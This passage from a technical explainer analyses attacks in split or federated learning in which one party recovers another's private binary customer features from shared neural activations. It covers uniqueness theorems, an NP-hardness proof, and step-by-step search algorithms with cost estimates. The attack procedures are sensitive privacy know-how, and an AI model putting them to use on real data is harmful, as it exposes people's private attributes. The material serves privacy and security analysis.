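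To prove this, let v be any binary column of length n. Together, v and the b binary features span at most b + 1 dimensions. The d − b continuous columns have random directions, and n-dimensional space has at least d − b dimensions beyond that span, so with probability one no nonzero combination of them lies in it. Therefore no combination of the features that uses a continuous column equals v. Because there are finitely many choices of v, this holds for all of them at once with probability one. The maximum number of binary columns in the span of all the features therefore drops from 2^d to 2^b. In the four-record example b is 1, which is why only one nonzero candidate survived.

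Numbers in business databases can break this rule because they are often exactly related. For example, a table might list the price of each customer's order with and without delivery, where delivery is either free or 5 euros. The difference between the two prices, divided by 5, is a binary column that shows who paid for delivery. This column records a true fact about the customers, although it is not one of the features.

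### One neuron and any finite set of values

So far, the retailer has needed at least d neurons, because with fewer, the features don't all lie in the span. *Identifiability for Blind Source Separation of Multiple Finite Alphabet Linear Mixtures* (Behr and Munk, 2015) showed that a single neuron can be enough when all the features take values from a known finite set. Behr and Munk call this set the alphabet and the hidden features sources. Their theory covers any finite alphabet of real numbers, not just {0, 1}.

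They first assumed that the weights are positive and add up to one. Two conditions then guarantee that the weights and features are unique up to order. First, different combinations of source values must give different sums, which is the no-collision condition from the known-weights problem. Second, each source must take the second-smallest value in the alphabet in some record where all the others take the smallest. For binary features, the second condition is separability.

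The proof is a procedure for finding the weights. Suppose that three binary features have the weights 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, and that the observer sees the activations 0, 0.2, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.8. The smallest nonzero activation, 0.2, must be the smallest weight. The observer crosses out 0 and 0.2, and the smallest number left, 0.35, is the second weight. The observer crosses it out along with 0.55, which is 0.2 + 0.35. The smallest remaining number, 0.45, is the third weight, and the observer crosses it out along with 0.8, which is 0.35 + 0.45. Nothing is left, so there are three features, a number the observer did not need to know in advance. The observer can now tell from each activation which features a person has.

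If a neuron's weights can also be negative, Behr and Munk require 2d + 2 special records instead of d. Two of these records have the smallest and largest activations that the weights allow. The other 2d are each one step away from one of these extremes, with one record per source at each extreme in which only that source has changed.

If the records are independent, or follow a Markov process that can reach every combination of values, the probability that the answer is not unique shrinks exponentially as the number of records grows. For two independent binary features with positive weights that add up to one, Behr and Munk calculated that this probability is exactly (1 − 2p(1 − p))ⁿ, where n is the number of records and each feature takes one of its values with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If both values are equally likely, the probability with ten records is 1 in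 1,024.

In simulations with three sources and the alphabet {−2, 1}, the answer became unique after 4.4 records on average, but it took 14.8 for every source to have appeared alone.

Despite the exponential rate, this can be slow with many features. For d balanced, independent binary features, it takes an average of 2^d × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d) records for each to appear alone at least once. This is about 700 records for eight features but 3.8 million for 20. The answer may become unique much earlier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it before then.

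The result also requires that the neuron have no continuous inputs, because a continuous feature would obscure the gaps between the sums. Behr and Munk wanted to establish when recovery is possible in principle and did not propose a method for noisy data. The theorems about spans are more relevant to a social network whose profiles include continuous features such as age or income.

### Quadratic relations between features

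*Binary Component Decomposition Part II* (Kueng and Tropp, 2019) studies the retailer's problem for tables in which every feature is binary and the weights are arbitrary. Its condition for uniqueness is Schur independence, which means that the constant column, the d features, and the products of all pairs of features are linearly independent. The product of two features is a column with a 1 for everyone who has both.

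Schur independence means that the people in the table do not all satisfy the same quadratic equation, apart from equations such as x² = x that hold for any binary feature. Two blood types x and y violate this condition because xy = 0 for everyone. Home ownership x and having a mortgage y also violate it, because xy = y for everyone. A table with just two features is Schur independent when all four combinations of their values occur, and only then.

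A short calculation shows why this makes the answer unique. Suppose that v = c₁x₁ + … + c_dx_d is binary, where x₁, …, x_d are the features. Then v² = v in every record. Expanding the square gives

c₁²x₁ + … + c_d²x_d + 2c₁c₂x₁x₂ + … = c₁x₁ + … + c_dx_d.

Since the features and their products are linearly independent, the coefficients on both sides must agree. So c_i² = c_i for every i, and c_ic_j = 0 for every pair i ≠ j. Each coefficient is therefore 0 or 1 and at most one is 1, so v is a true feature or the zero column. If the constant column is also in the span, the same calculation leaves only the features, their complements, the zero column and the constant column.

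Kueng and Tropp also require W to have full column rank, and under these conditions their algorithm finds the features in polynomial time. Schur independence is easy to check, so a passive party could test its own table before sending any activations. Schur independence requires at least 1 + d + C(d,2) records, or 37 for eight features, because there cannot be more independent columns than records.

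Luh (2026), in *Linear Independence of Random Boolean Tensor Powers at the Dimension Threshold*, determined how many records random features need to be Schur independent. For d sign columns, Schur independence means that the constant column and the products of pairs, 1 + C(d,2) columns in total, are linearly independent. With fewer than 1 + C(d,2) records, these columns are always dependent. Luh proved in September 2026 that 1 + C(d,2) records are enough, with a probability that approaches one as d grows. The paper uses n instead of d, so it writes the threshold as 1 + C(n,2).

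The proof treats each record as one linear equation for the coefficients of an unknown quadratic expression that is zero in every record. There are 1 + C(d,2) coefficients, so that many independent equations leave only the zero expression. Luh first showed that all but the last few records almost certainly contribute new equations. Any nonzero expression still possible after those records must contain many products that share no features, and such an expression is rarely zero for a random new record. Each of the last few records therefore probably contributes a new equation too.

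The best earlier guarantees, by Tropp, required more than d² records, by a constant or logarithmic factor. One of them bounds the probability of failure by d² · exp(−n/d²), where n is the number of records and d is the number of features. For eight features, this bound first drops below 1% at 561 records, while Luh's threshold is 29. However, Luh's bound on the failure probability shrinks more slowly than 1/√d and contains unspecified constants, so it gives no figure for eight features. With 1,000 records, Tropp's formula gives a failure probability of at most about 1 in 100,000.

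Luh applied the theorem to a different recovery problem, which Kueng and Tropp (2021), in *Binary Component Decomposition Part I*, had solved under the condition of Schur independence. There the observer sees an n-by-n matrix

A = τ₁s₁s₁ᵀ + … + τ_ds_ds_dᵀ,

where s₁, …, s_d are hidden sign columns and the weights τ₁, …, τ_d are positive and add up to one. The entry for two people is the total weight of the features on which they agree, minus the total weight of those on which they differ. Luh's result extends Kueng and Tropp's recovery guarantee to random sign columns with as few as 1 + C(d,2) records. With high probability, the decomposition is then unique for all positive weights at once, even compared with decompositions into a different number of sign columns.

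The retailer has no such matrix. It can calculate ZZᵀ = XWᵀWXᵀ from the activations, but WᵀW generally has nonzero off-diagonal entries, which mix different features.

Luh's theorem is still useful for the retailer's problem, because Part II also relies on the hidden columns being Schur independent. Kueng and Tropp showed that a table of zeros and ones is Schur independent exactly when its sign version, with a constant column added, is too. Random sign flips make the constant column as random as the others, so the threshold for d balanced, independent binary features is 1 + C(d+1,2) records. For eight features this is 37, the smallest number of records that could work.

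The answer can be unique well below this threshold. With 20 features, Schur independence requires at least 211 records, so a table with 200 records can't have it. But if the features are balanced and independent, then by Irmatov's inequality the probability of a false candidate is below one in 100 billion. The retailer's true features would almost certainly be the only candidates, but Kueng and Tropp's guarantee that their fast algorithm finds them wouldn't apply.

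## The NP-hardness proof and what it leaves open

Kueng and Tropp's fast algorithm works only for some tables, and there may be no method that is fast for all of them. Ye and colleagues proved that the decision version of the attack, deciding whether the column span of a given matrix Z contains a nonzero binary vector, is NP-hard. Every matrix is the table of activations for some inputs and weights (take X = Z and let W be the identity), so the theorem applies directly to the unknown-weights problem.

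Without the word "nonzero" the answer would always be yes, because of the zero column.

Ye and colleagues prove NP-hardness by a reduction from Exact Cover, which Richard Karp proved NP-hard in 1972. The reduction turns every instance of Exact Cover into a matrix whose span contains a nonzero binary vector exactly when the answer to that instance is yes. A fast method for finding binary vectors in spans, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, would therefore also give a fast method for Exact Cover.

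### Exact Cover as a matrix

An instance of Exact Cover is a set U and a list of subsets of U. The problem is to decide whether some of the subsets together contain every element of U exactly once. For example, let U = {1,2,3}, with the subsets S₁ = {1,2}, S₂ = {3} and S₃ = {2,3}. S₁ and S₂ form an exact cover, but S₁ and S₃ do not, because both contain 2.

Ye and colleagues' matrix has one column for each subset and one extra. For this instance it has eight rows and four columns. The last column of the table is the sum of the matrix's four columns weighted by the coefficients (1,1,0,1), which select S₁, S₂ and the extra column.

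| Row | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | Extra | Result for (1,1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Identity 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Identity 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Element 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Element 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Element 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Size | 4 | 2 | 4 | −6 | 0 |

The first four rows are an identity matrix, so they copy the coefficients into the result. If the result is binary, every coefficient must be 0 or 1, and the coefficients show which subsets are selected.

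The next three rows record which subsets contain each element, with −1 in the extra column. If the extra column is selected, each element's entry is the number of selected subsets that contain it, minus one.

The last row contains twice the size of each subset and, in the extra column, minus twice the size of U. All its entries are even, so the result in this row is even. The result must also be binary, so it is 0. If the extra column is selected, the selected subsets must therefore have the same total size as U.

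Both the membership rows and the size row are needed. Selecting only the S₁ column gives binary values in the membership rows (1, 1 and 0) but 4 in the size row. Selecting every column also gives binary values in the membership rows (0, 1 and 1), even though elements 2 and 3 are covered twice, but the size row is again 4. Selecting S₂, S₃ and the extra column passes the size test because the two subsets have a total size of three, but the entry for element 1 is −1 because neither subset contains it.

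### The proof in both directions

In general, suppose U has p elements and there are m subsets. The matrix then has p + m + 2 rows and m + 1 columns, and a computer can write it down quickly. We can assume that no subset is empty, since an empty subset covers nothing.

Suppose first that there is an exact cover. The subsets in the cover and the extra column get coefficient 1, and the other subsets get 0. The identity block then contains only zeros and ones. Each element lies in exactly one selected subset, so each membership row gives 1 − 1 = 0. The sizes of the selected subsets add up to p, so the size row gives 2p − 2p = 0. The result is binary, and it is nonzero because the extra column has coefficient 1.

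For the other direction, suppose that some combination of the columns is binary and nonzero. Because of the identity block, every coefficient is 0 or 1. The combination's entry in the size row is even and binary, so it is 0. If the extra column had coefficient 0, the selected subsets would have total size 0, so no subsets would be selected and the combination would be zero, a contradiction. So the extra column has coefficient 1, and the selected subsets have total size p.

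Each membership row is now 0 or 1, so each element lies in one or two selected subsets. If any element lay in two, the total size would exceed p, because the other elements each contribute at least one. So every element lies in exactly one, and the selected subsets are an exact cover.

Removing S₂ from the example leaves no exact cover, because only S₁ contains 1, only S₃ now contains 3, and both contain 2. The matrix now has seven rows and three columns, and its size row is (4, 4, −6). The seven nonzero choices of coefficients give 4, 4, 8, −6, −2, −2 and 2 in that row. None of these is 0 or 1, so the span contains no nonzero binary vector.

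### The same difficulty with known weights

An observer who knows the weights faces a similar obstacle, since recovering binary features from even one neuron with whole-number weights is a subset sum problem. Hittmeir (2025) notes in *Fine-Grained Deterministic Hardness of the Shortest Vector Problem* that subset sum is the eighteenth problem on Karp's list, where it is called "Knapsack".

The Exact Cover example also shows why subset sum is hard. Each subset becomes a base-4 number with one digit per element. S₁ contains elements 1 and 2, so it becomes 110, which is 20 in decimal. S₂ becomes 001, or 1, and S₃ becomes 011, or 5. An exact cover has to add up to 111, or 21. No element is in more than three subsets, so no digit of the sum can exceed 3 and nothing carries over to the next digit. The only way to get 21 from 20, 1 and 5 is 20 + 1, which selects S₁ and S₂.

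So a neuron with weights 20, 1 and 5 and an activation of 21 encodes the whole instance. But for 100 subsets of a set of 100 elements, this method needs base 101 and produces weights of up to about 666 bits, while networks typically store weights in 32 bits or fewer. When the weights are short whole numbers, the problem is easy to solve for one neuron. If 100 features have positive weights of at most 1,000, there are at most 100,001 different sums, and the observer can add the features one at a time to list the sums that are reachable.

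With several neurons, the problem is NP-hard even without long weights. Finding a vector x of zeros and ones with Wx = z, for whole-number W and z, is 0-1 integer programming, which is also on Karp's list. Exact Cover is the special case in which each subset is a feature and each element is a neuron, with weight 1 for the subsets that contain it, weight 0 for the others, and an activation of 1. In the small example, this gives three independent equations for three unknowns, which ordinary algebra solves. The hard instances have fewer independent neurons than features.

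The unknown-weights problem leads to equations of the same kind. In the four-record example, the entries of any column in the span satisfy v₃ = v₁ + 1.4v₂ and v₄ = v₁ + 0.4v₂. For a binary column, v₁ and v₂ are unknown zeros and ones, and each further user adds a subset sum equation whose total is 0 or 1. The retailer must find a single choice of v₁ and v₂ that satisfies all the equations.

### A lower bound that has lost its support

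A proof of NP-hardness doesn't by itself show how slow a method must be. Until October 2026, researchers usually answered that question by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, every method for 3-SAT with N variables needs at least 2^(cN) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true when it consists of clauses joined by "and", each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or".

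A lower bound for subset sum follows from this. Hittmeir states that if ETH is true, no method can solve subset sum with d weights in 2^o(d) steps, where o(d) stands for anything that grows more slowly than d. That would rule out a running time such as 2^√d for the known-weights problem.

ETH is false. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented an algorithm that one of Anthropic's internal models had found without human input. OpenAI published a similar result at the same time, and both results have computer-checked proofs. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler, 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

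The lower bound for subset sum may still be true, but ETH no longer supports it. In the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow explains that OpenAI's algorithm does not improve on the best methods for subset sum, which still take roughly 2^(d/2) steps. Translating subset sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the algorithm to help. A formula for adding d weights of b bits each needs on the order of d × b variables. If the weights have about d bits, that is d² variables, and a method slightly faster than 2^(d²) steps can be far slower than trying all 2^d records.

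Some instances of Exact Cover get a better bound. If each element lies in at most three subsets, a formula can express the problem using only one variable per subset. For each element, the formula requires that at least one of the subsets containing it is selected and that no two of them are. The new algorithms therefore solve these instances in 2^o(m) steps, where m is the number of subsets. Exact Cover remains NP-hard under this restriction, so the bound also applies to an NP-hard family of Ye and colleagues' matrices.

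This makes no practical difference to an attacker. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input larger than that.

### Whether P equals NP

Fast methods may also still exist for all of these problems. P is the class of yes/no problems that have fast methods, and NP is the class in which every yes answer has a quickly checkable proof. If P equals NP, there is a fast method for finding binary columns, because checking a proposed column only requires solving linear equations.

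The P versus NP question dates from 1971 and was still open at the end of November 2026. In *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, Maier (2026) describes a public attempt by a group of AI agents and does not think it has brought an answer any closer. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described the problem as unsolved on November 28. On the same day, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported speculation about unpublished breakthroughs in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

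According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on November 23 that VP and VNP, two algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Researchers had considered proving this a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The result concerns how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require, and it doesn't settle whether finding binary columns is hard.

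### Knowing that a binary feature exists

The theorem is about deciding whether a binary column exists, but the retailer often knows that one does. For example, the social network may have told it that the profiles include marital status. One might hope this makes the problem easier.

Knowing that a span contains a nonzero binary column doesn't make the column easy to find in the worst case. Suppose a program quickly finds such a column in every span that contains one, and we know a limit on its running time. We could then use it to decide whether any given span contains one. We run the program until it stops or reaches the limit, then check its output. If the output is a nonzero binary column in the span, the answer is yes. Otherwise the answer is no, because the program would have found a column if there were one. A fast search would therefore give us a fast way to answer the decision question,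 which is NP-hard.

Conversely, an observer with a fast method for the decision question could use it to find a column, one person's entry at a time. It first takes the columns in the span whose entry for person 1 is 0, which form a smaller span. If the smaller span contains a nonzero binary column, the observer writes down 0 for person 1 and continues to person 2 with the smaller span. Otherwise it writes down 1 and continues with the larger span. After n steps it has the entire column, so search and decision differ in difficulty by at most a factor of about n.

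### Knowing that the answer is unique

The retailer may also know from the uniqueness theorems that there is only one binary column to find. But that column can still be hard to find. The span in the worked example contains exactly one nonzero binary vector, and nothing in the construction makes larger instances with this property easier.

Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved a general result of this kind in 1986. They showed that if a fast method could find the solution of every logical formula that has exactly one, then every problem in NP would have a fast randomized method.

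Their proof adds random conditions to a formula to try to leave exactly one solution. Each condition requires an even number, or an odd number, of the variables in a random set to be true. About half of the solutions satisfy each condition. With the right number of conditions, the chance that exactly one solution survives is at least one in eight. We don't know the right number in advance, but we can try every possible number, repeat each attempt several times, and check whatever the method returns.

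This carries over to binary columns. One can translate a 3-SAT formula into an Exact Cover instance with the same number of solutions. Ye and colleagues' reduction also preserves this number, because each exact cover corresponds to exactly one nonzero binary vector in the span. So a fast method that works for every span with a single nonzero binary column would give fast randomized methods for all of NP.

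This does not conflict with Kueng and Tropp's polynomial-time algorithm, which requires every feature to be binary and the table to be Schur independent, a stronger condition than uniqueness. The worked example does not meet the first requirement because its four-dimensional span contains only one binary column, so the other three features can't be binary.

### How much protection this gives the passive party

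The theorem gives the social network very little protection. NP-hardness describes how the problem scales as d grows without limit, but the passive parties in Ye and colleagues' experiments have only 6 to 15 features. The time for an exhaustive search is exponential only in d, so the search is short with this few features. Ye and colleagues conclude that an exponential-time attack can still be practical, especially since the active party collects the activations once and can then work on them offline.

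Even for large d, the theorem only concerns the worst matrices. Typical instances of an NP-hard problem can be much easier, as they are for subset sum. Hittmeir describes a result by Coster and colleagues that almost all subset sum problems can be solved with a subroutine for finding the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points), provided the weights have enough digits relative to how many weights there are.

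There is no particular reason to expect real tables to be among the worst ones. The constructed matrices are unusual only in the rows outside their identity block, since the retailer can recombine the columns of any Z so that the rows for d users form such a block. Apart from one row of even numbers, the other rows contain only −1, 0 and 1, in a pattern that encodes a combinatorial puzzle. The corresponding rows in the four-record example, (1, 1.4) and (1, 0.4), come from ordinary measurements.

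If W has full column rank, Z has the same span as X whatever the weights are, so training the network can't make the span harder to search either. Any difficulty must come from the passive party's data.

On the other hand, having many records does not guarantee that the search is easy. If we copied every row of a hard matrix 1,000 times, the search would be exactly as hard as before. Additional records help the retailer only if they contain new information. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether real tables with hundreds of features are easy or hard to attack.

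The theorem also covers only exact recovery. If the retailer found a column that gave the correct marital status for 95% of users, most of them would have lost their privacy, but the retailer would not have solved the NP-hard problem.

For these reasons, even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that the activations are safe to share. Cryptographers need problems that are hard for nearly all randomly chosen keys, but Ye and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that nearly all of the social network's profiles are hard to recover.

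### Cuts at deeper layers

The passive party might get more protection by keeping more layers of the network and sending activations from a later layer. In their 2022 preprint, Ye and colleagues wrote only that their attacks stop working in this case, because the nonlinear steps destroy the linear relation between X and Z. In the journal version, they added that their impossibility and hardness results still hold, so recovery is at least as hard as when the network is split at the input layer.

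They give no separate proof, but the extension is easy for the impossibility result. Rotating the features and the first layer's weights together leaves the first weighted sums unchanged, so everything that later layers compute from them is unchanged too.

The hardness claim for deeper cuts is plausible if the observer knows the later layers, because a deeper network can pass a value through a nonlinear step without losing it. For example, if the step sets negative values to zero, one neuron can take z as input and another −z, and subtracting the second output from the first gives back z. The problem for deeper cuts then includes the original problem as a special case.

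For the case where the observer knows none of the weights, Ye and colleagues appeal to the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with enough neurons can approximate practically any function. They infer that for any input, some weights would produce the observed activations. But if every binary column fits, deciding whether a fitting column exists is trivial, because the answer is always yes. The passive party would then be safe because the observer couldn't tell the candidates apart, not because the search takes too long.

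This argument also assumes that the network can be as large as necessary. Suppose a passive party with the bank data's 41,188 records and eight features keeps two layers of 200 neurons each. These layers have about 41,600 weights, while the active party receives more than 8 million activations. With so few weights to adjust, the network probably can't reproduce all of those activations from most false columns. But a deeper cut rules out the linear algebra that makes the search manageable, so the observer would have to fit an unknown nonlinear network to test each candidate.

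## Exhaustive search and its cost

When the cut is at the input layer, the retailer can test any column of zeros and ones by solving linear equations. The entries for d suitably chosen people determine all the others, so the simplest attack tries the 2ᵈ combinations of zeros and ones for those people instead of all 2ⁿ columns.

### The search step by step

The attack by Ye and colleagues works as follows:

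1. Pick d linearly independent columns of Z and put them in an n-by-d matrix B.
2. Pick d people whose rows of B are linearly independent. These rows form an invertible matrix B′.
3. Take one of the 2^d − 1 nonzero patterns v′ of d zeros and ones, and solve B′c = v′ for the coefficients c.
4. Compute Bc, which has an entry for each of the n people.
5. Keep Bc if every entry is 0 or 1. Then return to step 3 with the next pattern.

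Trying every pattern is certain to find any binary column in the span, because the column's entries for the d chosen people are one of the patterns. The version in the 2022 preprint stops at the first binary column it finds, while the journal version tries all the patterns and returns every binary column.

In the four-record example, the retailer can use the columns of neurons 1 and 2 and the rows of users 1 and 2. B′ then has the rows (2.2, −0.4) and (0.5, 1.5), and the three patterns give these coefficients:

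| Users 1 and 2 | Coefficient of neuron 1 | Coefficient of neuron 2 | User 3 | User 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 3/7 | −1/7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 4/35 | 22/35 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 19/35 | 17/35 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

As before, only the pattern (1,0) survives, and it extends to the true feature, (1,0,1,1).

The retailer also learns the coefficients 3/7 and −1/7 from the search. The continuous feature has weight 1 in neuron 1 and 3 in neuron 2, so it cancels when the activations are combined with these coefficients, leaving only the binary feature. If a fifth user later produces the activations 0.7 and 2.1, the retailer computes 3/7 × 0.7 − 1/7 × 2.1 = 0, so this user's binary feature is 0. As long as the weights stay the same, the retailer can find the feature for every future user this way without searching again.

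If all the features are binary and the search returns exactly d columns, the retailer has the whole table X, except for the order of its columns. It can then solve Z = XWᵀ for the social network's weights W.

### Counting the operations

Computing Bc takes about nd multiplications for each pattern, so the whole search takes on the order of

nd · 2^d

operations. The number of records appears only as a factor, whereas a search through all columns of zeros and ones would have to solve 2ⁿ systems of equations. With 100 records and eight features, that is about 10³⁰ systems, compared with 255 patterns. For the bank data set, which also has eight private features, the pattern search needs about 84 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in less than a second.

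In exact arithmetic, the retailer can pick any d people whose rows are independent. With rounded numbers, the choice matters because if two of the chosen people have almost the same activations, B′⁻¹ has very large entries and magnifies the rounding errors. Rank-revealing QR factorizations, which are standard numerical routines, determine the rank of the matrix and pick suitable rows and columns.

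### An earlier use in genetics

Slawski, Hein and Lutsik presented the same search in *Matrix factorization with Binary Components* at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2013, nine years before Ye and colleagues' preprint. Ye and colleagues do not cite that paper in the journal version of their attack, so they probably found the method independently.

Slawski and colleagues wanted to analyze DNA methylation, a chemical modification that is either present or absent at a given site on a cell's DNA. A blood sample contains several types of cell, so a measurement gives only the fraction of DNA that is methylated at each site. The sites correspond to the retailer's customers, the cell types to the hidden binary features, the samples to the neurons, and the proportions of the cell types to the weights. Because the proportions add up to one, the search needs only 2^(d−1) patterns.

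The data covered 500 sites in 12 blood samples with four main cell types, so there were just eight patterns to try. Slawski and colleagues calculated reference profiles from the known proportions of the cell types in each sample. The search did not use these proportions, and its profiles matched the reference at 96% of the entries. The fit improved little beyond four components, which suggests that the method can also find the number of cell types.

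### Discarding patterns early

The retailer can compute each pattern's entries one user at a time and drop the pattern as soon as an entry is neither 0 nor 1, rather than computing all n entries for every pattern. In the four-record example, user 3 alone rules out both false patterns, so the retailer needs user 4 only to confirm the true one.

A person's row of B can be written as a combination of the d chosen rows, with coefficients a₁, …, a_d. That person's entry is then a₁v₁ + … + a_dv_d, where v₁, …, v_d is the pattern, so only patterns that make this sum 0 or 1 remain possible. If none of the coefficients is zero, at most C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) patterns give each of these values, by the Littlewood–Offord lemma. With 20 features, at most 369,512 of the 1,048,576 patterns remain, or about 35%. This upper bound on the share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d as d grows.

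This bound describes the worst case, in which many patterns give the same sum. If the table contains continuous features, the coefficients are usually irregular numbers such as 1.4, so a false pattern rarely gives exactly 0 or 1. Even for purely binary tables, Slawski and colleagues found that the reduction was typically larger than the lemma guarantees.

They also estimated that if every further person reduced the patterns by at least the factor in the lemma, about d people would eliminate all the false ones, and the computation would fall from nd · 2^d to d² · 2^d. That assumption is plausible but unproven, and it fails for some people in binary tables. For instance, a person with the same features as one of the d chosen people has one coefficient equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and so rules out no patterns. And when the span contains 2^d binary columns, there are no false patterns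 to eliminate.

Discarding patterns early removes most of the dependence on n, but the search still has to start checking every pattern, so its running time remains exponential in d.

### Integer programming

To avoid trying the patterns one by one, Slawski and colleagues turned the search into an integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints whose unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the d entries of the pattern, each 0 or 1. For every other person there is a constraint

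0 ≤ a₁v₁ + … + a_dv_d ≤ 1.

User 3 in the four-record example gives the constraint 0 ≤ v₁ + 1.4v₂ ≤ 1. Setting v₂ to 1 would make the sum at least 1.4, so v₂ must be 0, which removes two of the three patterns at once. Solvers do this systematically by fixing a few of the unknowns and checking whether any choice of the rest could satisfy the constraints. If none could, they discard every pattern with those fixed values.

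The constraints allow any entry between 0 and 1, so they are looser than the original requirement. For example, User 4's constraint admits the pattern (0,1), which gives 0.4. The retailer therefore has to check the solver's answers. It also has to exclude the zero pattern. A second form of the Littlewood–Offord lemma suggests that the looser constraints still remove many patterns. If every coefficient is at least 1 in absolute value, at most C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) patterns give a sum strictly between y and y + 1, for any number y.

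Slawski and colleagues used the commercial solver CPLEX to solve problems with up to 80 hidden columns, for which there are about 10²⁴ possible patterns. The tables had 1,000 rows of random binary entries, with the probability of a 1 set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. In every experiment the solver returned the true columns and no others. In *Topics in learning sparse and low-rank models of non-negative data*, Slawski (2015) plotted the computing times for 10 to 80 columns on a scale that ends at 1,000 seconds, so even the largest problems apparently took no more than about 17 minutes.

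This is the strongest evidence here that 2^d is not a barrier in practice for typical tables. However, the method is not guaranteed to be fast, because integer programming is itself NP-hard. The test tables were also noiseless and entirely binary, with independent entries, so the timings may not carry over to customer data.

### Searching noisy activations

The exact search fails if the activations contain errors. Rounding can turn an entry of 1 into 0.9999998, which a program can handle with a small tolerance. But if the social network deliberately adds noise, the span of Z may contain no binary column.

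Ye and colleagues therefore also gave an algorithm that looks for the nonzero binary column closest to the span of B. The squared distance of a column v from the span is the smallest value of ‖Bc − v‖², the sum of the squared errors over all n people, for any choice of coefficients c. Ordinary least-squares regression finds the best c for a given v. Trying every v would again take about 2ⁿ regressions, so the algorithm fits the coefficients to a small sample of r people.

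It chooses the sample by leverage scores, which measure how strongly each person's row can influence the regression. Someone with an unusual combination of features has a high score, while someone who resembles thousands of others has a low one. The algorithm draws r people with probabilities proportional to their scores and rescales their rows so that those with a low probability of selection count for more. For each nonzero pattern of r zeros and ones, it then

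- finds the coefficients that best fit the pattern on the sample,
- uses them to compute an entry for every person outside the sample, and
- rounds each of those entries to 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

Finally, it compares the resulting columns and returns the one closest to the span. The cost is on the order of nr · 2^r.

Ye and colleagues proved that if r is of order d log d/ε², then with constant probability the squared distance of the returned column is at most (1 + ε) times the smallest possible. Let v* be the best column. One of the patterns tried matches v* on the sample, unless v* is all zero there, a case that needs a separate argument. By a known theorem on leverage scores, the coefficients fitted to that pattern are nearly as good for all n people as the best ones. Rounding sets each entry outside the sample to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the rounded column is at least as close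 to the fitted values as v* is.

Running the algorithm repeatedly raises the probability of success. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues ran it 20 times and kept the column with the smallest error. If each run has a 50% chance of meeting the bound, the chance that all 20 miss it is about one in a million.

The sample size is a bigger problem. For eight features and ε = 0.5, d log d/ε² is about 67, ignoring the unspecified constant in front of it, so the algorithm would have to try 2⁶⁷ patterns, or more than 10²⁰. Ye and colleagues instead used r = d + 1, which the theorem does not cover. This means 511 patterns for eight features, and they reported that it was enough in their experiments. With r = d, the coefficients would normally fit every pattern exactly and absorb all the noise in the sample, and adding one person does little to average out that noise.

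A column can also be close to the span without being a true feature. Any column with a single 1 has a squared distance of at most 1 from any span, because every span contains the zero column. The algorithm always includes one such column, (1,0,…,0), in its final comparison to cover the case where v* is zero on the sample. With 10,000 records, the true feature can be closer to the span than this useless column only if its typical error per person is below about 0.01. Rounding errors are far smaller than that, but deliberate noise may not be. An attacker could ignore columns with very few 1s, but the theorem doesn't cover that version either.

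*Matrix factorization with Binary Components* also gives a version of the search for noisy data. It uses a singular value decomposition to find the d directions in which the data vary most, and discards the rest as noise. It then tries the patterns on d people as before, rounds every resulting column, and keeps the columns that rounding changed least. In simulations with 1,000 records, ten features and 20 neurons, this was almost as accurate as a method given the true weights, as long as the standard deviation of the noise was at most 0.06. One of the paper's conference reviewers pointed out that, unlike the exact search, this version has no guarantee of recovery.

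### Measured running times

In the preprint, Ye and colleagues timed C++ versions of both their algorithms on a rented Amazon server, which they listed as having 32 virtual processors and 16 GiB of memory. They used random data with 5,000 and 10,000 records, since the running time depends only on the size of the input. They measured times for 10 to 28 features and extrapolated to 29 and 30 with the formula C · d · 2^d, where d is the number of features and C is a constant fitted to the measurements.

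Running time grew almost in proportion to the number of records and exponentially with the number of features, consistent with the theory. According to the formula, 28 features take about 730,000 times as long as 10. The noise-tolerant algorithm with r = d + 1 took about twice as long as the exact one, which makes sense because one more person in the sample doubles the number of patterns.

The operation counts show roughly where the limit lies. The table below assumes 10,000 records and a computer that performs 100 billion multiplications per second. The last column assumes that the retailer discards patterns early, checking only two people per pattern on average.

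| Features | Patterns | Time if all entries are computed | Time with early discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 2 seconds | under 1 millisecond |
| 30 | 1 billion | 54 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 51 days | 15 minutes |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 180 years | 13 days |
| 60 | 10¹⁸ | 220,000 years | 44 years |

Ye and colleagues' exact algorithm computes every entry before checking any of them, so their measurements probably overstate how long an attack would take. Discarding candidates early would let the search handle about twelve more features in the same time. They also correctly argue that an attacker can let the search run for weeks or months and divide the patterns among many processors, but a thousand times as much computing power adds only about ten features.

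### More values and more parties

The retailer can also search for features that take q known values by trying q^d patterns instead of 2^d. For 12 features, that is 4,096 patterns for two values, 531,441 for three and about 244 million for five.

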